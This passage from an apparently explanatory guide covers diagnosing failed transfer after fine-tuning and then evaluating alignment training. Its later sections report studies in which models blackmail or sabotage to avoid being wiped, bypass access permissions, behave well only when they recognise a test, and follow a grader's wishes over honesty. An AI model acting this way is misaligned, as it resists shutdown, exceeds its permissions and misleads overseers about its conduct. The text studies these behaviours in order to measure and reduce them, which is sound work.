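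Vinitsky uses this to explain why people still rely on variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old. Better algorithms may exist, but a few benchmark results give a reader little reason to expect them to work elsewhere, while PPO has succeeded in games, robotics and language models. Vinitsky argues for this explanation without measuring it, and PPO's survival could have other causes, such as good software and familiarity. Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks, with an agreed rule for ranking them. This would take a lot of compute, since even 50 seeds can be too few to separate two algorithms on one benchmark, and the benchmarks might still not resemble the reader's problem. The database team can choose relevant tests more easily, because it can find out which databases its customers use.

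## When transfer fails: finding the cause and changing the training

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on shop databases by 20 points but brought no useful gain on hospital records. Several faults could produce that result, and each needs a different fix. The checker may be rewarding bad queries, which training on more shops won't correct, or the model may have memorised a dozen shops, in which case it needs to train on more of them and a better checker won't help.

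A good first step is to read failed attempts, using only validation tasks. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort their agents' failures into eight types. In WebShop, losing track of earlier information accounted for 4.3% of failures after training in WebShop and 21.9% after training elsewhere. Patterns like this can suggest a cause but rarely establish it, since a missing skill and a bad habit can lead to the same mistake. Four common causes can be tested more directly, and one run can have several of them.

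### The reward was a flawed proxy

The team's checker runs each query on a test database and compares the rows it returns with the right answer. Suppose the database holds only orders from 2025. A query for 2025 sales that doesn't filter by year will still return the right rows and earn full reward. Training then makes such queries more likely, and they return the wrong rows on any database that also has orders from other years.

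This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Before training, passing the checker is fairly good evidence that a query is right. Training then reinforces any query that passes, including those that pass for the wrong reason.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human scores for every response would have cost too much, so they used a large *reward model*, which predicts what people prefer, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised a language model against those. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed

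$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from their starting values, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, it peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the whole gain is lost by the time d reaches 7.4.

Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, give a recent example from image generation. Their training method proposes small changes to an image and accepts one only if the reward rises enough to justify the size of the change. In one run, the reward came from a model that predicts how attractive an image looks. They scored the same images with four other evaluators:

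| Evaluator | Before training | After 50 updates | After 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (the reward) | 5.16 | 8.84 | 9.66 |
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.099 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.56 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 20.62 | 19.90 | 18.43 |
| HPSv3 (human preference) | −6.58 | −5.90 | −6.71 |

Saini and colleagues write that scores from every other evaluator collapsed, but HPSv3 scores barely changed. A team that used HPSv3 as its only additional evaluator would have missed the damage, so it's safer to use more than one.

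Because all five evaluators scored the same images, a change of prompts can't explain why one score rose while others fell. A team can test any reward the same way, by scoring the ID tasks again with a measure that doesn't share the reward's faults. If that measure stays flat or falls while the reward rises, the reward is at fault. The database team could run its queries on a second shop database with different rows, or have an engineer check 50 of the queries by hand. If the real shop gain is 4 points instead of 20, there was little improvement to transfer.

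Repairing the specific fault can work well. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained language models on mathematics with a reward that never checks the answer. It pays the model for writing text that the original model considers likely. These are a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's scores on MATH-500:

| Reward | Early-stopped checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
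|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the original model | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| The same, ignoring the marker that ends the answer | 63.1 | 60.0 |
| Correct final answer | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer text is usually less likely. The top-row reward therefore favours short answers, and training on it eventually ruined the model. Removing the end marker from the calculation prevented most of the collapse. With a reward for correct answers, the point at which training stopped made almost no difference.

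Another remedy is to add a second measure to the reward. When Saini and colleagues trained on PickScore plus HPSv2.1 rather than PickScore alone, HPSv3 rose to 6.53 instead of 4.00 after 50 updates, and PickScore was almost unchanged. However, the images became less varied. HPSv3 is also from the same family as HPSv2.1, so it isn't a fully independent check. Once a measure is part of the reward, the team needs a different one to check the result.

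### The model had memorised the tasks or seen them before

A model's score can rise on tasks it has already seen without rising on new ones. The model may have learned the answers to its training tasks during fine-tuning, or the test tasks may have appeared in its pretraining data.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the reward was random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had already memorized the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for about 55% of the questions, but for almost none from a test published after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement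 on these problems, but random or wrong rewards didn't.

Leakage probably explains only part of the gains from uninformative rewards, since training can also make a model more consistent on questions it already solves some of the time. Mittal and colleagues' likelihood reward works this way, and its best MATH-500 score was only about three points below the correct-answer reward's. However, that result also came from a Qwen2.5 model, on a test that had leaked to related models. With a newer Qwen model and harder competition problems, correct-answer rewards did consistently better.

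The database team can run the completion test on its own tasks by giving the starting model half of each question and comparing the results with questions written last week. It should also rewrite some shop tasks, changing the products, dates and quantities so that the answers change but the difficulty doesn't. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
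|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop tasks | 45 | 65 | +20 |
| Rewritten shop tasks | 44 | 49 | +5 |

Fifteen of the 20 points gained on the original tasks disappear on the rewritten ones. The "before" column shows whether the rewritten tasks are simply harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test was. Here the starting model finds both sets about equally hard, so the memorisation must have happened during fine-tuning. If the starting model had scored 60 on the original tasks and 44 on the rewritten ones, that would suggest the original tasks had leaked before fine-tuning.

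The remedy is to delete leaked tasks and near-copies, and to generate new variants so that the model rarely sees the same task twice. Removing leaked test tasks makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't make the model better at hospital queries.

### The training conditions were too few or too alike

Researchers who trained agents on video games were the first to measure how much training variety is enough for transfer. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. Agents trained on 16,000 levels still did worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Procgen followed in 2019 with 16 games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap.

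Ghosh and colleagues used Procgen to test LEEP, the ensemble method they developed from the zookeeper argument. It trains four policies together:

1. Draw four overlapping sets of levels from the training levels, by sampling with replacement.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, and penalise it for disagreeing with the combined policy.
3. To get the combined policy, take the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescale these numbers to add up to 1.

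Suppose one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while the other three do the reverse. The highest probability any policy gives is 0.9 for both directions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. It favors one action where the policies agree and varies its actions where they disagree, which helps it avoid repeating a mistake forever. Xi and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a language model agent. After training on household chores, it got stuck on a search task, issuing nearly the same query again and again.

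With 200 training levels, LEEP beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of random actions during training, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty helped less than LEEP. Training four copies of a large language model would be expensive, and these experiments don't show whether doing so would help.

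To test whether variety is the problem, the database team can train for the same number of steps on 3, 6 and 12 shops. If the hospital score rises with the number of shops, the team should collect more shops. If only the score on new shops rises, the training set probably lacks some other kind of variety, such as different table layouts.

Adding variety doesn't always require new tasks. Liu and colleagues did it with the irrelevant text mentioned earlier, such as a remark that the wall is blue. They added it to half of the training attempts and left the tasks and rewards unchanged. These are the success rates after training on WebShop from V2, the starting model with a supervised warm-up:

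| Tested on | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 14.1 | 9.0 | 11.8 |

The added text cost one point of the gain on WebShop itself. Over all the training environments and both starting models, it raised 11 of 15 OOD scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. But the ALFWorld score of 25.8 is the only one of the 15 that is higher than before training, so the method mostly limited the damage. (The paper also gives percentage changes, but those for V1, the model without a warm-up, don't follow from its success rates.)

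Liu and colleagues also compared agents that reason step by step with agents that act without reasoning first. After training on ALFWorld from V2, the WebShop score was 30.5 with reasoning and 1.0 without it. Reasoning gave the higher score in 13 of the 17 OOD comparisons, and three of the four exceptions were on Sokoban. But in three of the seven training runs, the agent without reasoning gained more on the environment it was trained on, so choosing by ID score would have favoured the version that usually did worse elsewhere. The researchers switched reasoning off during both training and testing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from training.

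A remedy that takes more resources is to train in several environments. Xi and colleagues trained their 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model mostly kept what it had learned in the first environment. Training on WebShop and then TextCraft gave a score of 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and the WebShop score barely changed from 86.5.

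Results in the three environments outside each pair were less consistent. Training on WebShop and then BabyAI raised the TextCraft score by 15.6 points. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so a second environment can undo transfer from the first. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the easier environment helps.

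They also trained on all five environments and got similar scores whether they trained on them one after another or mixed together. This is a good way to make one model competent in those five environments, but it can't show transfer because no unseen environment was left to test on.

### The model drifted further than the task required

Reward training also changes things that the reward doesn't depend on, such as wording, length and behaviour on other tasks. Developers can limit this with the penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, introduced earlier with GRPO. The objective then becomes:

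$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become compared with the reference model, π_ref. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. For a question that the reference model answers correctly 27% of the time, the formula from Ni and colleagues gives the ideal result:

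| Penalty β | Success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 1.07 |

A heavier penalty therefore lowers reward on the training tasks. The last column is also the smallest KL divergence that could produce each success rate. Raising the database model's average success rate on shop tasks from 45% to 65% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.08 on those tasks. The divergence in real runs is larger, partly because some tasks start with a success rate near zero and partly because training makes changes that the tasks didn't require.

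In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its older abilities it lost, after both SFT and reward training. Reward training usually caused less forgetting. Like Huan and colleagues, they attribute this to on-policy data, which tend to lead the model to a solution near its starting point. When they built SFT examples from the solution closest to the starting model, SFT caused even less forgetting than reward training. A team whose SFT stage causes the damage can try training on the model's own correct answers instead of another model's.

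To test for drift, the team can plot hospital scores against KL divergence for its saved checkpoints. A fall in hospital scores after the shop score has levelled off would suggest drift. But other things change along with the divergence during training, so the team should also train with a heavier KL penalty and compare the two runs at equal shop scores.

The evidence that penalties help is mixed. Liu and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.01 when training on ALFWorld, but the model's scores still fell from 38.3 to 30.5 on WebShop and from 18.0 to 10.0 on SciWorld. Mittal and colleagues found that lighter penalties gave higher and more stable MATH-500 scores, although they often measured the distance from a sharpened version of the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early.

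Stopping early has a price too, as the longer Sokoban run by Liu and colleagues shows:

| V2 trained on Sokoban | 150 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on Sokoban | +35.7 | +68.4 |
| ALFWorld score | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| SciWorld score | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| WebShop score | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Stopping at 150 steps would have saved about three points each in ALFWorld and SciWorld, but it would have lost three points in another environment and nearly half of the Sokoban gain. Few teams would stop there unless they cared a lot about the first two environments.

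Saini and colleagues found stopping points that gave up less of the gain. They decided in advance to stop before any evaluator outside the reward fell clearly below its earlier best. This lost about 1% of the gain in a run trained on HPSv2.1, 11% with CLIPScore and 17% with ImageReward. With PickScore, they didn't need to stop. The rule depends on measures from outside training because the training reward was still rising.

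### Training reward is a poor guide to transfer

A rising training reward shows that the optimiser is working, but it may be a poor guide to performance even on new tasks from the same source. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained two models on a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, split the accumulated change in each weight matrix into separate directions, kept only the strongest, and enlarged it to match the size of the original change.

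Ordinary GRPO reached a much higher training reward, but its test accuracy on the same puzzle was only slightly better. Ye and colleagues call this *implicit reward overfitting*, since much of the extra reward didn't carry over to new puzzles. The gap in training reward could also have arisen because each simplification briefly disrupted the model and lowered its average reward. The evidence comes from curves for two models on one task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

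Ye and colleagues don't recommend their method as a remedy, because it damages other abilities. They applied the simplification once to four finished models trained only with rewards. Each lost about 3 to 4 points on two tests of general knowledge and one of safety. The change in the weights was as large as before, so its size alone can't explain the loss.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, looked for a link between training reward and later performance in a set of 58 GRPO runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models on different selections of mathematics problems and tested them on other mathematics benchmarks. Across runs, the correlation between final training reward and benchmark accuracy was −0.18. Across the averages of seven selections it was +0.03, though seven points are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Some of the 7B results were:

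| Training problems | Final training reward | GSM8K | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated olympiad set | 0.775 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Random 10% | 0.470 | 83.8 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Lowest 10% by circuit score | 0.265 | 85.8 | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| All 17,000 problems | 0.200 | 83.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The circuit score measures how strongly a problem activates 46 parts of the model that matter for reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that the selection with the lowest reward generalised best, but in their table the full set had a lower reward and the worst Minerva score of the four, so low reward is no better a guide to generalisation than high reward.

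The rewards in this table also come from problems of different difficulty. A model that reaches a reward of 0.775 on problems it finds easy hasn't necessarily learned more than one that reaches 0.265 on hard problems. The results are a good reason not to choose training data by final reward, but a rising reward may still be informative when the data stay the same.

Selecting problems by circuit score isn't a reliable fix either. Training on the lowest-scoring problems gave better results than training on a random selection on three benchmarks and worse results on two. On a narrower pool of olympiad problems, selection made no detectable difference, and with a 1.5B model, training on the highest-scoring problems worked better.

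### Changing the prompts or changing the reward

If the earlier tests don't show whether the reward or the choice of tasks is at fault, the team can vary them separately. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics and open-ended conversation in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 questions from many subjects, or 5,000 chat requests. The reward came either from a *verifier*, which checks the final answer, or from a reward model, which scores the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

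| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on the choice of prompts or reward. Training on chat requests improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics, though mathematics with a verifier kept an advantage on harder competition problems. For conversation, switching to the reward model added only 4 points with mathematics prompts but 13 with prompts from many subjects, and chat prompts added another 13. A team that wanted better conversation would therefore need to change both the prompts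 and the reward.

These are large transfers from runs with no drift penalty. The starting model had no instruction training, so some of the gains in code and conversation may come from learning to give usable answers. In mathematics, most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors. A language model judged the conversations, and it may share the reward model's preferences. Yin and colleagues checked three of the runs with a different judge, which gave much lower scores but still put the chat-trained model well ahead.

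Training on both mathematics and chat, either in sequence or mixed together, can combine the benefits of each. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2 on MATH-500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. That was the best mathematics score of any 4B run, but it took twice the training, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was lower than with chat alone. An equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, all scored by the reward model, gave 78.6 on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with the original amount of training.

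### Testing a remedy without using up the test

The 400 hospital tasks stopped being a held-out set when the team used the result to plan a repair. If the team now tries four remedies that have no effect and keeps the one with the best hospital score, that remedy will look about 2.5 points better than it is because of the winner's curse (assuming independent standard errors of 2.4 points). The team needs OOD scores to tell which remedy works OOD, but once it has used those scores to choose, they are no longer unbiased evidence of transfer.

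Saini and colleagues handled this by making every design decision on the first 64 prompts of a 200-prompt benchmark and holding out the other 136. PickScore rose by 1.36 on the held-out prompts and by 1.35 on all 200, so their choices hadn't visibly inflated the result.

That split guards against luck, but all 200 prompts come from one benchmark. If the database team chooses a remedy for its hospital score, that remedy may work only on hospital records, and new hospital tasks would not reveal this. The team should develop its remedies on hospital records and keep another source, such as insurance claims, unopened until it has chosen a remedy and written down what result would count as success. If the remedy falls short on the insurance claims and the team changes the training again, it will need another unopened source.

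## Judging alignment training by tests it was not aimed at

The scores discussed so far measure whether a model does its tasks correctly. *Alignment training* is meant to change how a model behaves while doing them, such as whether it tells the truth, respects its permissions and accepts being shut down. These gains can also be limited to situations like those in training, but that is harder to notice than wrong answers. A customer who gets the wrong rows from a query will complain, while misconduct may appear only in unusual situations that nobody is watching.

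A narrow fix can also make the test useless. Suppose the database team finds that its agent bypasses access permissions in 20% of test scenarios where it can't otherwise finish the job. A model with this fault would pass 50 such scenarios in a row with probability 0.8^50, about one in 70,000, so passing all 50 would be strong evidence that the fault was gone. But if the team then trains the model on thousands of similar scenarios, the test can't distinguish a model that has learned to respect permissions from one that has only learned what to do in scenarios like these, because both will pass all 50.

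### Training on copies of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem. The main test puts the model in fictional dilemmas where it can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something unethical. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that the employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers also used a separate automated assessment for a wider range of misconduct.

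Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas, averaged over the three kinds. To reduce this, the researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, collected responses, and used a language model to discard any response that took the unethical option. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the roughly 10,000 remaining transcripts, but the misconduct rate only fell to 15%.

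Next they added instructions to the prompt while collecting responses, such as to work openly within established rules and leave the final decision to humans, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often reasoned about the ethics of the situation, where many of the earlier ones had just ignored the unethical option. This worked much better:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
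|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The responses used for the second and third rows contain the same action, so a reward that checked only the action would score them equally. This matters for reward fine-tuning because collecting a model's responses and training on those that pass a check is close to reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. A team could reward its model for turning down every bribe and still reinforce responses from which it learns very little.

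### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The data in the last row look quite different from the test. The user faces the dilemma, and the model only gives advice, without tools. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

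Training on three million tokens of advice data matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that imitated the test. The advice-trained model also had the best overall misconduct score of the experimental models on the wider assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct on held-out audits. They call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

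A similar pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the imitation dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The advice data's effect depended on more than their looking unlike the test. In the last step of making them, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The researchers also made the data with the fault in mind. They began by giving a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests.

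The researchers also compared many versions of the data by their scores on the dilemmas, which made the dilemmas a validation set. The difference between 22% and 1% is too large for selection among versions to explain, but the result on the wider assessment is better evidence of transfer.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault arose because nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tools. In an unfamiliar agent scenario, they suggest, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including how AIs behave in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.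 In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training for harmlessness.

One experiment added new environments to the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's existing environments were mostly chats in which a user makes a harmful request. The researchers kept the requests but added tool definitions, which were never useful for the task, and wrote more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model). Adding these environments made misconduct in the dilemmas fall faster during training, even though the model never had to act as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect small but significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much the tool definitions contributed.

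Most of the other experiments used supervised training, which was quicker to repeat. The researchers say the same prompts had similar effects in reward training, but give no figures. Anthropic was testing its own models, mainly at two sizes, with its own assessment. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### An effect that fades with distance

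OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a related method. *Midtraining* is an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three runs with a model about the size of o4-mini. One run added 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose the right action, another added the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same supervised and reward training on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

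The researchers tested the models at increasing distances from the documents:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on | Good documents best, bad documents worst |
| Multiple-choice questions drawn from an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents mostly similar, and both at least as good as none |
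| Agent tests, including impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

Midtraining would have looked like a success if judged only by the multiple-choice questions. The chat tests are harder to interpret, because the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in them behave well. The later reward training also improved conduct on most of the chat tests, though it contained nothing about safety.

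OpenAI's study of beneficial behaviour, described earlier, added conversations with rewards for such behaviour and found the broad improvement that midtraining had not produced. Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked several less interesting explanations.

The first possible explanation was that the conversations themselves helped, whatever the reward. But a model trained on the same conversations and rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model with the original reward improved on seven, so the improvement depended on the reward.

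More frequent refusals don't explain the result, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused. Training did increase refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The second increase is small in absolute terms, but ordinary users would see nearly twice as many refusals.

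Here too, the gains were smaller on tests further from the training data. The model outscored the baseline by 20 points on new conversations of the kind it had trained on, and by an average of 9 points on the 53 out-of-distribution tests. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 of those tests that use data from real ChatGPT traffic, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some tests may have left less room for improvement, so distance from the training data may not explain all of the difference.

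### Why one method carried over and another didn't

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, help explain the difference between these results. They also trained models on documents before fine-tuning, but the documents discussed a *model spec*, a written description of how the model should behave and why. In a toy example, they wrote two specs for a model that prefers cream cheese to Brie. One explained such preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of a model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

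The cheese conversations fit both explanations, so the earlier documents determined how the models generalised. Similarly, the training tasks in the Alice and Bob experiment could not show what either character would do under the other label.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations with no tools. For two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the misconduct rates were:

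| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result in the last row. But Li and colleagues wrote this spec to address self-preservation, the motive that the dilemmas test, so the spec was aimed at the fault even though the conversations looked nothing like the test. With enough fine-tuning data, the reasoning conversations alone also brought Qwen3's rate close to zero, so the advantage of the documents may be smaller in a long training run.

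Putting the four methods next to each other suggests what might matter:

| Study | Training aimed at conduct | What else the model trained on | Conduct on distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documents about other AIs' choices | Reasoning tasks, without safety training | No consistent effect |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents and stories based on a constitution | General chat | Improved |
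| Li and colleagues | Documents explaining a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Improved greatly |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for the model's own conduct | Standard reward training at the same time | Improved on most tests |

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the third column matters. OpenAI's model was trained on text about good conduct but not on acting that way, because all its later training rewarded correct answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reward training, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so their finding doesn't show that the benefits would last through long training on mathematics and code.

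Giving reasons for good conduct is probably part of the explanation too, but it can't be all of it, because OpenAI's documents also included the AI's reasons for avoiding the other action. They were about particular choices by fictional AIs, though, not principles the trained model was supposed to hold. The studies also used different models and different amounts of data, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

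The distant tests may also be less distant than they seem. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a test of deception and a test of cheating on code may both depend on a general tendency to be honest. They looked for such connections by comparing scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI's models. The average rank correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but far too weak to predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. So even if broad tendencies exist, a team has to test each kind of misconduct it cares about.

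Developers still can't assume that alignment training will improve behaviour broadly. Writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published the results on advice and stories seven months earlier.

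### A model may notice that it is being tested

If a model can distinguish the tests described so far from real use, they can be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use, even if they are out-of-distribution in every way the team thought of.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of test scenarios and always behaves well in those. In the rest, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *m*. The test will then report a misconduct rate of

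$$m_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,m$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 25% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of test cases, its measured misconduct rate is 20%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 5%. Measured misconduct has dropped by three quarters, but the model's users would see no improvement. Adding more held-out tests wouldn't help if the model recognised those just as often.

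*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests. The model had recognised when it was being tested, and this affected the result. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on imitation dilemmas, which is a second reason to distrust its scores. Training on thousands of these dilemmas might even teach a model to recognise tests, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure that.

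The model's written reasoning can reveal some of this, but a model doesn't always write down what it has noticed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where it believed it was being evaluated without saying so. Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

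One response to models recognizing tests is to make the tests more like real use. Anthropic updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, in January 2026 to make the scenarios more realistic, according to its Alignment Science Blog. Jagadeesh and colleagues went further by using prompts from real traffic. Their model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16 tests, so spotting artificial prompts can't explain all of the improvement. But the gains were smaller than on the other tests, as we would expect if the model recognized those, and the researchers don't rule out recognition as a contributing cause.

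### A model may work out what its grader wants

The reward-seeking described earlier can also make a model behave well when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. It is hard to detect from ordinary scores because a reward-seeking model and an honest one can give identical answers when a grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to measure it.

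Their method is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train the first on invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. Train the second on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same honesty test.

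If the second copy is more honest than the first, the model is following the grader over the company's leadership. Using two opposed authorities helps rule out that the documents just made honesty more prominent to the model.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reward training run for OpenAI's o3. On harmless preferences about coding style, the models sided with the grader more as training progressed, while their response to other authorities changed much less. On two honesty tests, beliefs about what the grader wanted had little effect on an early checkpoint's behaviour but a large effect on a late checkpoint's. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

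These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how released models behave. The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The reading for an open model was much larger after Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained the model to exploit flawed rewards. The method also correctly identified which authority each of three other models had learned to please.

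Punishing misconduct during alignment training could make a reward-seeking model more accurate about what graders punish, without improving its behavior when it expects no grading. More varied training may not solve this. In Anthropic's experiment, varied environments improved conduct on a held-out test, but in the toy model described earlier, enough variety allowed reward-seeking to take over. Either a real improvement in conduct or a shift to reward-seeking could raise a held-out score, so a team would need to vary what the model believes about grading to find out which one its training had produced.

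### What an evaluation plan should keep separate

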